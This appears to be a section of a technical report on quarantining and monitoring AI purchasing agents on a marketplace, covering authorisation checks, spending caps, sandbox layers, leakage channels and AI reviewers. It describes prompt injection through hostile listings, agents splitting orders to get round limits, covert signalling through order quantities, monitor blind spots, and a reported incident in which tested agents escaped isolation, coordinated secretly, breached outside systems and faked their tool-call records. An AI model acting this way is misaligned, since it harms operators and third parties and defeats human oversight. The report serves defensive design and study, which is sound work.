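An instruction in the agent's prompt can't reliably ensure that refusal, since a hostile listing may be written to override the prompt. The alternative is to authorise actions outside the model. Ordinary software checks each tool call (the agent's request to run a function, such as placing an order) against a rule before the function runs.

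Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out one version, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. When the agent makes a call, the software goes through these steps:

1. It refuses the call if the passport is expired, suspended or otherwise inactive.
2. It refuses if the passport doesn't list this kind of action.
3. It looks up the rules for the action and refuses if there are none.
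4. It refuses if the agent's identity has not been verified to the level that the rules demand.
5. It compares the details of the call, such as the amount and currency, with the limits and refuses at the first breach.
6. It refers the call to a person if the passport requires approval, and otherwise allows it.

Every decision produces a signed record with a reason. No AI model takes part in the decision, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. If the checking service is unavailable, the call fails. The software released with the paper did not yet carry out the referral in step 6. The median check took 53 milliseconds on the vendor's servers, excluding network time, or about one second a day for 20 orders.

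A platform needs both this authorisation check and a sandbox. In one of Uchibeke's examples, an agent with a $100 limit tries to make a $500 payment through a service it is allowed to use. The sandbox lets the payment through because the connection is permitted. A second AI model that screens for bad intent may also pass it, because the payment looks ordinary. The authorisation check blocks it because it exceeds the limit. The sandbox is still needed because the check can't contain code that is already running.

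The evidence comes from a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under the most restrictive one. The restrictive result is nearly automatic, though. Uchibeke describes that policy as allowing no capabilities and setting a $0 limit, which would block every transfer, although another passage says it allowed transfers to approved recipients. The contest shows that persuading the model left the rule unchanged. It doesn't show how well a rule can allow good orders while stopping bad ones, which is what a quarantine needs. The comparison omits the contest's three middle levels, which might have been more informative. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the software and ran the contest.

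The check judges each call separately, so an agent could make many small payments that together exceed a total limit. The sample passport includes a daily cap, but enforcing one requires a running total. Uchibeke leaves that to a draft of the next version, which is also meant to add rules for delegation. A marketplace that builds its own running total should reserve the money before it approves an order. Otherwise, if two orders arrive together and each fits within the last $200 of the budget, both could be approved even if their total exceeds it.

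The rules also need to use the right facts. Eykholt and colleagues found lists of permitted and forbidden text patterns too weak, because a permitted command can have unforeseen uses. They recommend structured requests and rules based on context, such as who the user is and how sensitive the data are. An order should give the supplier, part number, quantity and address as separate fields, so that each can be checked. The total should be calculated from the marketplace's own price list, since a misled agent may report the wrong amount.

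Uchibeke's software runs inside the framework that operates the agent. The purchasing agent's framework is on the manufacturer's computers, so the marketplace would depend on the manufacturer to keep the check switched on. Running the check at the marketplace's own ordering function is safer because every order has to pass through that function.

### Working out an exposure cap

A daily limit doesn't by itself say how much an agent can lose, because the agent continues until someone notices the fault and stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that the purchasing agent may place 20 orders a day at up to $200 each, and that the marketplace needs three days to notice a fault. The most it can spend wrongly is

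20 × $200 × 3 = $12,000.

If the manufacturer runs five copies of the agent, one for each factory, and the same update misleads all of them, the total is $60,000, even though each copy has stayed within its limits. Caps should therefore apply to the owner as well as to each agent. An owner-wide limit of $4,000 a day brings the total back to $12,000, however many copies the manufacturer runs.

The marketplace can reduce this figure in three ways. Noticing faults within one day would cut it to $4,000. If noticing still takes three days, the marketplace could use the 24-hour hold to cancel the last day's orders, which would limit the loss to about $8,000. Or it could cap the value of orders that nobody has reviewed. At a cap of $4,000, the agent would stop after 20 full-sized orders and wait for a person to check them. This limit holds even if faults take longer to notice than the marketplace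 expects, provided the reviewer recognises a bad order. However, a harmless agent that reaches the cap would sit idle until the reviewer is free.

These figures limit spending, but the loss can be smaller or larger than the amount spent. It is smaller if the manufacturer can return some of the goods, and it might be larger if a missing part stops a factory. In the earlier example with imperfect sorting, if every harmful agent cost the full $12,000 in quarantine instead of $5,000, the highest acceptable chance of harm would fall only from about 12% to about 11%. The change is small because most of the expected cost comes from harmful agents that probation releases by mistake.

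### Limits that Google and Discord already use

Large platforms have capped unverified software for years. Google does so for apps that ask for a user's data through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access without handing over their password. Discord does so for bots and other apps that join its servers, as it calls its communities. The main limits appear in Google's *Manage App Audience*, Discord's *Getting Your App Verified* and Discord's *Updated Requirements to How Apps Access Data in Servers*:

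| Software | Limit | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Google app in testing | 100 named test users, whose consent lapses after seven days | Publish the app and complete any verification it needs |
| Google app, published but unverified | 100 new users in total, each of whom sees a warning | Verification by Google |
| Discord app, unverified | 100 servers | A checklist and an identity check on the owner |
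| Discord app that reads sensitive data | Under 10,000 users without a review | A review, repeated every year |

Google's limits apply to apps that request sensitive or restricted data. An app that requests only a name, email address and profile is exempt from the test-user list and the seven-day expiry. Verification takes more work for more sensitive data. According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, an app that handles restricted data through an outside server needs a yearly security assessment by a Google-approved assessor. Google warned in an older help page that verification can take several months.

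A cap can be set on the wrong quantity. Until June 2026, a Discord app needed a review to read messages, member lists or online status only once it had joined 100 servers. A bot in one very large community could therefore reach a huge number of people without a review. Discord (2026) now bases the requirement on the number of users instead. A marketplace would make the same mistake if it limited the number of orders but not their value, or limited each agent but not its owner.

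Google's cap on new users covers the whole life of a project, and nobody can reset it. The purchasing agent's $4,000 cap resets daily, so the agent could spend $120,000 in a month of probation. The marketplace should add a limit on total spending. The seven-day expiry is also worth copying, because the agent's permissions would then lapse if everyone forgot it was on probation.

A fixed cap can obstruct the review that is supposed to lift it. When an app has used up its 100 users, sign-in stops working, so Google's *In-app Testing* asks the developer to build a separate test project that lets Google examine the app. A marketplace should reserve part of an agent's budget for the marketplace's own tests. Discord used to stop an app from joining new servers while it waited for a data review. Discord's *A Note to App Developers* says the app can now keep growing during the review, and the developer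 has 90 days to apply before the app loses access to the data. This avoids holding back harmless apps, but it lets a harmful one reach more people in the meantime.

Google also lets an organisation's administrator mark an app as trusted, which can lift the 100-user cap and the seven-day expiry for that organisation's own users. Similarly, a supplier that knows the manufacturer could accept larger orders from the manufacturer's agent and bear the extra risk, without changing the limits that protect other suppliers.

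Google decides whether to lift its limits by examining the app and the data it asks for. Discord decides on data access from what the developer submits about the app's purpose and data handling. Neither company relies mainly on observed conduct, so an app could serve 99 users perfectly for years and still need the same verification to go further. Their caps are good models for limiting harm, but the companies did not design them to produce the evidence a probation needs.

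### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

Quarantine limits can be so wide that they change nothing. If the purchasing agent would normally place 20 orders a day worth $200 each, a cap of $4,000 a day won't block any of them. The agent is then treated like an admitted one, unless the marketplace monitors it more closely or stops it sooner. An auditor can test the limits by replaying a month of orders from admitted agents against the quarantine rules. If the rules would have blocked or delayed almost none of those orders, the quarantine depends almost entirely on its monitoring.

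Limits can also be so narrow that the agent has little or no chance to fail. Suppose an agent with a fault that spoils one order in 100 may place only one order a day, with one trusted supplier. The marketplace would have about a 26% chance of seeing the fault within 30 days. With 20 orders a day, the chance would be over 99%. If the fault appears only when the agent reads a hostile listing, it may never appear while the agent buys from a trusted supplier, however long the probation lasts.

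Reducing the value of each order is therefore usually better than reducing the number of orders. At twenty orders a day, cutting the value of each from $200 to $50 reduces the three-day exposure from $12,000 to $3,000 and leaves the marketplace as many orders to judge. However, small orders may not tempt a dishonest supplier to attack the agent, and a dishonest owner could behave well until the limits rise. The marketplace should let the agent read the full range of live listings, require approval for larger orders and use the simulator to test how the agent handles large orders and hostile listings.

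## Isolating the agent and limiting what leaks

Checks on each order do not protect the computers that process the orders. If the purchasing agent only fills in an order form, it has little access to those computers. But if the marketplace also lets the agent run scripts on its servers, for example to compare suppliers' price spreadsheets, an instruction hidden in a spreadsheet could lead the agent to run a script that looks for other buyers' orders. The marketplace needs a boundary that blocks that access even if the agent follows the instruction.

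The boundary can't enclose the whole agent, because its model runs on computers that belong to the manufacturer or the model's developer. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes a setup that deliberately separates a model from its tools. The model runs outside the sandbox, and testing software called Inspect sends its commands into the sandbox to run. A marketplace could treat the manufacturer's model the same way. The manufacturer would keep its model and instructions private, and the marketplace would decide which tools exist in the sandbox and what they can reach.

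The manufacturer would have to adapt its agent to those tools. Results would also travel back to the manufacturer's computers, so the sandbox couldn't keep anything secret once the agent had read it.

### The layers of the boundary

NVIDIA's AI red team, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems, wrote *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* about agents that write and run code. The guidance treats three controls as mandatory: restricting network connections, blocking writes outside the agent's workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. It recommends several others, including a separate kernel.

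Containers, a common way to package software, share the host machine's kernel (the core of its operating system), so one kernel fault can expose the host and every other agent on it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes breaking out much harder. NVIDIA also wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because software that checks an agent's tool calls can inspect the command the agent runs but can't track what happens once that command starts another program.

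Giving an agent a separate kernel adds little delay. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) presents an open-source sandbox that runs each job in a new virtual machine, of a type that starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds. But a separate kernel doesn't limit what the agent sends over the network or what it does with a password it holds.

The rules on files prevent an agent from making changes that outlast its task. Some files outside the workspace run automatically when a user logs in, and others set where programs send data. Configuration files can change how the agent behaves in every later job, and the code they start often runs outside the sandbox. NVIDIA would therefore let only a person edit them, by hand, and would not let the agent do so even with a user's approval. This means somebody at the marketplace has to install each new tool. The agent can still damage anything in its workspace,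 so the marketplace should put only copies there, and only the ones the current task needs.

Network restrictions stop an agent from sending data to arbitrary addresses and stop outsiders from taking control of the sandbox through a connection the agent opens. The usual method is an allowlist of permitted addresses. The purchasing agent's scripts may need only two, the marketplace's listing service and its ordering service. A longer list gives less protection. GitLab, a software development platform, runs agents in a sandbox with an optional list of more than 100 recommended addresses, which is off by default. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* warns that these addresses could be used to send data out.

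Even a short allowlist is only as safe as the services on it. An attacker who compromises an approved service can use the allowed connection as a route to the outside (InfoQ, 2026). An approved service can also pass data on while working normally, for example if it fetches web pages on request. Ghosh's sandbox controls which sites an agent contacts, but not what it sends them. Allowlists also hinder agents that legitimately need a new address. In Ghosh's system, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it and fails without approval.

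An agent can't leak an access key that it never receives. Tracekit Box gives the agent a placeholder, and a proxy outside the virtual machine replaces it with the real key when the agent contacts a site approved for that key. The agent can still use the key's authority through the proxy, so a misled purchasing agent could place a bad order.

The proxy also becomes critical software. Ghosh reports that automated tests with malformed inputs found nine faults in Tracekit Box, all since fixed. The most serious could have sent a real key to the wrong site and recorded the approved site as the destination. Some programs also don't work with a proxy that reads their encrypted traffic.

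Limits on processor time, memory and disk space keep one agent from slowing down the others or running up a large bill. They don't prevent harm that needs few resources, such as one wrong order. Limits that are too tight can also stop harmless work, such as comparing prices across thousands of parts. The number of approval requests an agent can send to human reviewers needs a limit too. Tracekit Box allows each virtual machine 30 new requests a minute and 16 waiting at once. An agent could therefore send 1,800 requests an hour, far more than anyone could read with care, so the marketplace should set a much lower limit.

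The last layer is to shut down and wipe the agent's machine regularly. Tracekit Box shuts down each virtual machine after an hour by default and keeps only the changes in the workspace. NVIDIA recommends this kind of cleanup because code and secrets otherwise accumulate. Wiping removes a hidden change before the next job, unless the change is in a file the platform keeps. But the purchasing agent's probation lasts for weeks, and a complete wipe would delete useful notes, such as which suppliers deliver late. The marketplace could rebuild the machine every night and carry over only the notes and open orders. It should copy the activity log to another machine before each rebuild.

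### What stronger isolation costs

These controls depend on a supervisor, the software that applies the rules and adds the keys. If the supervisor shares a machine with the agent, an agent that takes over the machine can change the rules. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, therefore put the agent and the supervisor in two virtual machines, and the hardware protects the memory of each from the other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own. It sends every request to the supervisor's machine, which goes through these steps:

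1. It checks the request against the policy for files or network addresses.
2. If the request needs a key, it replaces the agent's fake key with the real one.
3. It records the request in a log that the agent can't reach, with copies in a ledger on another computer.
4. It carries out the request and returns the result.

The researchers compared Airlock with a setup that kept everything in one protected virtual machine, running the OpenClaw agent on 12 tasks six times each.

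| Average per task | One virtual machine | Airlock | Airlock with outside ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | 95.0 s |
| Time on the local system | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | not given |

Airlock added 7% to the total time, and the ledger added another 4%. Time spent on the local system rose by 33%, but the total rose less because the agent spent most of each task waiting for its model. If each of the purchasing agent's 20 daily orders were one such task, the full system would add about three minutes a day. Large file transfers would slow down more, because data moved between the two machines at rates 51–70% below normal.

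These figures are approximate. The agent took slightly more steps with Airlock than without it, and tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner, so some of the difference is chance. The baseline already included one protected virtual machine, so the overhead compared with no isolation is higher. No processor with the necessary hardware was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues emulated it on a development board. They expect lower overhead on real hardware but haven't been able to measure it.

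Airlock also had to divide the test machine's three processor cores and three gigabytes of memory. The agent got two of each, and the supervisor used the rest. On a platform with hundreds of quarantined agents, this overhead may matter more than the delay.

Tracekit Box needs only an ordinary Linux server that can run virtual machines. Its virtual machines have no network card, and everything they send passes through a few channels that the host controls. Ghosh has not measured how much Tracekit Box slows an agent down. His full set of 13 checks took 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the system, but that doesn't show the delay on a normal task. The first version also leaves out another layer of protection that its virtual machine software offers.

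Neither design checks whether a permitted action is good. An order for 400 unnecessary bearings would pass through both if the policy allowed orders of that size. Airlock's guarantees also do not cover signals that an agent might send to a cooperating host through the timing of its requests.

The marketplace could reasonably start by giving the purchasing agent a separate virtual machine, a short allowlist and placeholder keys. A separate machine for the supervisor makes more sense when agents can run any code, or when one server holds valuable data from many customers.

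### Why some leakage remains

However well the platform builds these layers, leaks can still occur through the channels that make an agent useful. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore define and monitor every channel. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check what agents send out.

The researchers don't claim that this solves the problem. A highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or give them more than they can check. They would begin with narrow, controllable uses to learn which restrictions work.

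An agent can send a message through the quantities it enters on an order form. Suppose the purchasing agent can order any quantity from 1 to 1,000. Each quantity can then carry log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Twenty orders a day could carry 200 bits, enough for 25 characters of ordinary text. If the marketplace allowed only eight pack sizes, each quantity could carry 3 bits, and a day's orders about seven characters, but the manufacturer would sometimes have to buy more than it needs.

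An agent that still makes choices can always leak some information through them, so limiting the information it receives is more effective than limiting what it can send. An agent that has never seen another buyer's prices can't pass them on, however much information its orders could carry.

Leakage can take four routes. It can go outward through results that people act on, or inward as the agent gains data, tools or knowledge of the platform's defences. It can also go sideways between quarantined agents, or forward in the memory an agent keeps after release.

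### Results that go out and knowledge that comes in

An agent's results can do harm outside the quarantine even if nothing breaches the boundary. The purchasing agent might recommend a dishonest supplier, and the manufacturer's buyer might then sign a long contract with that supplier by telephone. NVIDIA's guidance excludes this kind of harm and leaves the user to deal with inaccurate or manipulated output. Caps on the agent's own orders wouldn't cover the contract either.

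The marketplace can hold results back until someone has checked them. Tracekit Box does this for changes to files. It returns them as a list of proposed edits and writes none of them until every file has been accepted or rejected. Files that run automatically or affect the next job need extra consent. If a write fails halfway, the software lists the files it has already changed but doesn't restore them, so a platform should keep a backup.

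Checking every recommendation would take too much time. It would be quicker to label everything the purchasing agent produces as the work of an agent on probation, and to ask for a check only when someone wants to rely on it for a large purchase. However, the label may lead suppliers to demand payment in advance from a quarantined buyer that has done nothing wrong.

The information that reaches a quarantined agent matters because it can make the agent more capable while the platform is still judging it. The agent reads prices, learns which employees answer messages and may find new tools. A daily reading limit slows this down. In a hypothetical case, the purchasing agent compares 30 listings for each of 20 daily orders, so it needs to read 600 listings a day, and a limit of 1,000 leaves some room. At that limit, it could see at most 6% of a 500,000-listing catalogue in 30 days. However, the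 manufacturer would lose the savings from a wider search.

The ban on changing configuration files also keeps the agent from adding tools to its sandbox. The platform has to sandbox the whole job, including the set-up. GitLab lets a project run a set-up script before the agent starts. The script runs outside the sandbox with the access tokens of the user who started the job, and anyone who can edit the project's configuration can change the script. A marketplace should run such scripts inside the sandbox and without real keys.

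Besides hiding the triggers for monitoring, Tomašev and colleagues would withhold information from all agents about the market's internal design and oversight. This is hard to do completely, because an agent can learn something from every refusal. For instance, when Tracekit Box blocks certain internal addresses, its reply includes the reason. A plain "not permitted" reveals less, but it also leaves an honest agent without the information it needs to correct its mistake.

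The marketplace can reduce this drawback by publishing its rules while keeping its detection methods secret. For example, it should publish a $200 limit on each order so that agents can avoid pointless refusals, but it should not reveal which listings are planted or which patterns trigger a review. The marketplace could also give the manufacturer fuller explanations of refusals after a delay, although the manufacturer might then pass them to its agent.

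### Contact between quarantined agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tried to isolate several models from the internet while testing them on cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models got around this isolation, communicated through unauthorised channels and gained access to outside systems. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

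Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, then spent six days at OpenAI with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. Greenblatt (2026), a summary by one of the investigators under the same title, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, in separate sandboxes, between 7 and 13 July. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR counted more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack.

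The incident shows that agents in separate sandboxes may still be able to reach one another through shared infrastructure. It doesn't show how likely an ordinary purchasing agent is to do anything similar, because these agents were highly capable, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the tests, and their tasks involved finding security weaknesses.

To deal with this, a platform can list every shared service and look for anything that one agent can change and another can read. On the marketplace, this includes product reviews, questions to suppliers, shared folders and stock levels. Checking agents two at a time isn't feasible, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs (1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2).

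The simplest countermeasure is to give each quarantined agent its own copy of the shared data. The copies take up storage and go out of date. If the marketplace refreshes them every hour, the purchasing agent may order bearings that sold out 50 minutes ago. Stock levels can leak information between agents even without a shared folder, because one agent's order for 400 bearings changes the number the next agent sees. The marketplace could show only "in stock" or "out of stock", but then the agent wouldn't know whether 400 were available until it tried to order them.

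On a larger scale, Tomašev and colleagues would divide an agent market into compartments with firewalls between them. An agent that runs code, for example, couldn't directly call one with access to data and would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway. The delay is part of the protection, but it also slows legitimate cooperation.

These measures don't isolate agents with the same owner from each other, because the agents can share information on the owner's computers. If the manufacturer runs five copies of its purchasing agent, the marketplace should assume that any information one copy obtains reaches the other four.

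Before the attack, OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The remedies in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* include confined execution, several layers of defence, regular automated security tests and better alerts. Even a small breach of a quarantine's boundary that does no damage should therefore stop new admissions until someone has found the cause.

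### What an agent keeps after release

The agent's memory can carry harmful content from quarantine into full access. The purchasing agent may have copied an instruction from a hostile listing into its notes, where it has no effect while orders are small. It may also remember suppliers' private contact details, or which listings the marketplace planted as tests.

Wiping the memory at release would remove all of this, along with everything useful that the agent had learned. It would also weaken the case for release, since the marketplace judged the agent with its memory and would be admitting one without it. The marketplace could instead keep only facts that fit a fixed form, such as the supplier's name, the number of orders and the average delay, and delete free text, where a hidden instruction is most likely to survive. The agent would then lose any notes that don't fit the form, such as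 a warning that a certain supplier's bolts rust.

The marketplace can delete the agent's memory only from its own servers. It can require the manufacturer by contract to delete any notes stored on the manufacturer's computers, but it has no reliable way to check that this has happened, so it should assume that the agent remembers everything. It should replace the planted listings regularly, which takes work, and cancel all quarantine keys on the day of release. A few test orders after any large deletion would show whether the agent still behaves roughly as before.

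### Choosing and testing a sandbox

Products sold as sandboxes differ widely. georgebuilds, in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, scores 26 of them on seven layers. The strength score runs from 0 to 4:

- 0 means no protection;
- 1 means that the agent can simply ignore the control;
- 2 means that software enforces it;
- 3 means that the kernel enforces it and the agent can't undo it;
- 4 means that the thing to be protected doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

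A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely an administrator can adjust each control. The published strength scores for four products and one combination look like this, with a dash for a layer that the product doesn't cover:

| Product | Separate machine | Resources | Files | Network | Credentials | Actions | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Code | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
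| nono | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Leash | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| E2B with Warden | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The taxonomy counts protection against data theft as adequate only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. E2B, Claude Code and Leash fail this test because the agent can read real keys. E2B fails despite having the strongest separation in the table, so a strong virtual machine is not enough to protect data. georgebuilds says such a machine gives a false sense of security if the network is open and the agent can read the keys.

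The scheme recommends combining products and taking the higher score on each layer, which is how E2B passes once Warden is added. This calculation assumes that both products handle the same traffic. If some of the agent's requests bypass Warden, Warden's better handling of credentials doesn't protect them.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion article by the chief executive of the software company Coder, praises the taxonomy but notes that nearly all its scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. It adds that the taxonomy has no layer for responses after the boundary fails, such as cancelling keys automatically, and doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person. The taxonomy is a first version that other specialists have yet to review, so its scores are better for finding questions to ask a vendor than for ranking products.

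GitLab's sandbox shows why a platform has to test the boundary on its own systems. If the sandbox software is missing or can't start, GitLab by default runs the agent's job without it. A warning appears in the job's log, but the network rules no longer apply, and the agent can reach any address its machine can reach. GitLab chose this default to keep jobs running.

A setting now makes such jobs fail instead, but it only checks that a command with the sandbox's name is available. A project that uses its own software image or set-up script controls which program that command runs, so GitLab doesn't guarantee isolation there. GitLab suggests using a firewall outside the job to restrict unprotected jobs.

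A quarantine should always refuse to run an agent when the sandbox is unavailable. Suppose the sandbox fails to start for one job in 200 and the purchasing agent runs 20 jobs a day. The manufacturer would lose about three jobs a month by refusing to run them, but otherwise those jobs would run unprotected. That loss is reasonable, although a long outage would stop every quarantined agent at once, including the harmless ones.

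Before it admits the first agent, the marketplace should run a harmless test program inside the quarantine and have the program try to:

- contact an address that isn't on the allowlist;
- read another agent's files;
- change a configuration file;
- find a working key;
- exceed its limits on memory and time;
- leave a file that survives the wipe;
- leave a message that a second test program can read;
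- start a job while the sandbox is switched off.

Every attempt should fail and leave a record. The program should also place an ordinary order, which should succeed, because a boundary that blocked everything would pass the other tests. The marketplace should repeat the tests after each change to the software. Ghosh's 13 checks run automatically whenever he changes the code.

Such tests try only a few known cases. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet told a capable agent to get out of Tracekit Box and watched what it does. The UK AI Security Institute increasingly tests how well agents can escape sandboxes, and is also researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes. A marketplace could hire specialists to run a similar trial on a copy of its systems with no real customers or keys.

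The results support only the claims that the marketplace has tested. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, treat a sandbox as an experiment with eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).

In the marketplace's case, U is the purchasing agent, E is the environment of listings and suppliers, B is the boundary, and C is the inputs that testers can vary, such as planted listings. M is the monitoring, I is the means of intervening, A is the stored evidence, and R is the remaining risk, including from whatever the agent does on the manufacturer's computers.

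Singh and colleagues assess the evidence on fifteen dimensions and limit each claim to the strength of the weakest evidence it needs. Suppose the marketplace has tested its allowlist thoroughly but has never checked whether files survive the nightly wipe. It could say with some confidence that the agent can't contact unapproved addresses, but not that each day's work starts on a clean machine, however well the agent did on the other tests.

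## Monitoring an agent during probation

Even inside a sound boundary, the purchasing agent can do harm with the functions it is allowed to use, for example by ordering 400 bearings when the factory needs 40. The marketplace therefore needs to record the agent's actions and pick out the few that matter.

### What to record

For every tool call, the marketplace should record:

- the time, the agent's key and the owner behind it;
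- the registered version of the model, instructions and tools;
- the function called and its full inputs;
- the listing or message the agent had just read, as it stood at that moment;
- the decision of each check and the rule behind it;
- the result or error.

The copy of the listing matters because a dishonest supplier can delete a hidden instruction once it has worked.

The record should also include refused attempts. Suppose the agent tries to place a $510 order, the $200 limit blocks it, and the agent then places three $170 orders for the same part. A log of only completed orders would show three ordinary purchases. If the log also includes the refused attempt, a reviewer can see that the agent may be splitting orders to get around the limit, and can ask the manufacturer about it.

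Tomašev and colleagues would also log the agent's prompts. The purchasing agent's prompts stay on the manufacturer's computers, so the marketplace can only require by contract that the manufacturer keep them and hand them over after an incident.

The record of an agent's actions must be kept where the agent can't change it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July learned to fake their tool calls, so the commands and outputs in their transcripts no longer matched what they had done. Investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. About 10% of the agents' activity was missing because their containers had been reset or their runs had ended early.

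The marketplace can avoid both problems by logging calls at its own ordering function. It should write one entry before a call runs and another when the result arrives, so that an interrupted call still leaves a record. Each entry can also include a hash of the previous one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes after it. Somebody who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the marketplace should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every day.

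A monitor can also miss whole categories of activity. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing how the AI developer Anthropic monitors its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring missed all calls by sub-agents. Changing one setting also disguised an agent's traffic as something else, making it much less likely to be monitored. A marketplace should therefore identify each call by the agent's key and ignore any label the agent supplies.

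High monitoring coverage offers limited reassurance. OpenAI reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of traffic, but some of its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Four kinds of monitor

| Monitor | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Breaches that someone foresaw, such as an order over $200 | Harm that stays within the rules | Writing and updating the rules |
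| Statistical alarms | Sudden changes in volume, price or supplier | Small or slow harm | False alarms when business changes |
| A second AI model | Actions that don't fit the task | Harm it can't see, or that builds up over several steps | A fee and a delay for each call |
| Human review of samples | Common faults, and problems that need local knowledge | Most rare events | Staff time |

Fixed rules rarely interrupt legitimate work. In *Parallax* (2026), a test of a layered checking system, the rules blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, although with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 6%. Fixed rules are weak against harm that nobody described in advance. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid harmful code inside tools that a coding agent had a good reason to run. Without a checker, 71.6% of these dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with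 69.6% when a checker applied rules and passed unclear cases to an AI model.

A statistical alarm measures how unusual an action is, which can differ from how harmful it is. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) includes an alarm that fires at 60 requests a minute. The researchers' test program sent about 250 a second, so the alarm produced many false positives. A factory restocking after a holiday could set off a similar alarm on the marketplace. The marketplace would at first have to judge a new agent with no record against figures from admitted purchasing agents.

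### How accurate are AI reviewers?

The best-documented AI reviewer is the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a review in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, checks each action that isn't exempt. If it flags an action, the same model checks that action again, this time reasoning before it decides. The reviewer is shown the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

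*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode by giving the agent tasks that deliberately left the target or the acceptable risk unclear. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested small, fast models that return a probability for each rule and write no text. The table shows the results for one of these models, Jev 1.14.

| Reviewer and test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions flagged |
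|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast filter only (Anthropic) | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, all actions on unclear tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | not given |
| Auto mode, only actions it reviewed (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Jev 1.14, one-sentence rules (Beno) | 10.7% | 30.6% |
| Jev 1.14, rules with examples (Beno) | 1.8% | 4.8% |

The tests differ too much to rank the reviewers. Beno counts missed rule breaches, and one action can contain several. Anthropic's 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since strengthened its reviewer, whose miss rate on test attacks by the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

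In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A marketplace can help reviewers check what the manufacturer has agreed to by asking it to file a purchasing plan each week. An order for 400 bearings is hard to judge unless the reviewer can compare it with a plan that lists 40.

Ji and colleagues also found that auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the user's project, although such edits made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. On the marketplace, an agent that can't place a large order might raise the quantity on a standing order, so the monitor has to cover every function that can lead to a purchase.

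Clearer rules can help a lot. When Beno added examples of what does and doesn't break each rule, all 23 models available at the time caught more harmful actions on the main test. The marketplace might start with the rule "do not order more than the factory needs". It could add that ordering 400 bearings when the plan calls for 40 breaks the rule, but ordering 50 from a supplier that sells packs of 50 does not.

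In Beno's later scenarios, Jev flagged 6.7% of harmless actions and missed 4.4% of breaches, so the improvement largely carried over. However, AI models wrote his test cases, and Beno works for a company that is building a product of this kind. Some cases included instructions aimed at the reviewer, but he doesn't claim that the results show resistance to deliberate attacks. He also found that reviewers missed far more breaches when they were shown only part of a long action, so a reviewer needs to see the whole action.

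Even the full text of a tool call may not reveal its effects. Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous task with a harmless twin that had the same request and command and differed only in the code inside the tool. Their AI reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it saw only the text of the conversation and command. They then ran each command in a sandbox before review and gave the reviewer a short report of the files the command had changed and the connections it had tried to make. With this report, the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. The median review took 3.2 seconds.

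The marketplace could run the agent's scripts on a copy of its data in the same way. It can't test a real order on a supplier, but it can calculate some of the effects beforehand, such as the total spent that week, and check whether the order duplicates yesterday's. This method covers only one run, and a tool may behave differently when it detects the sandbox.

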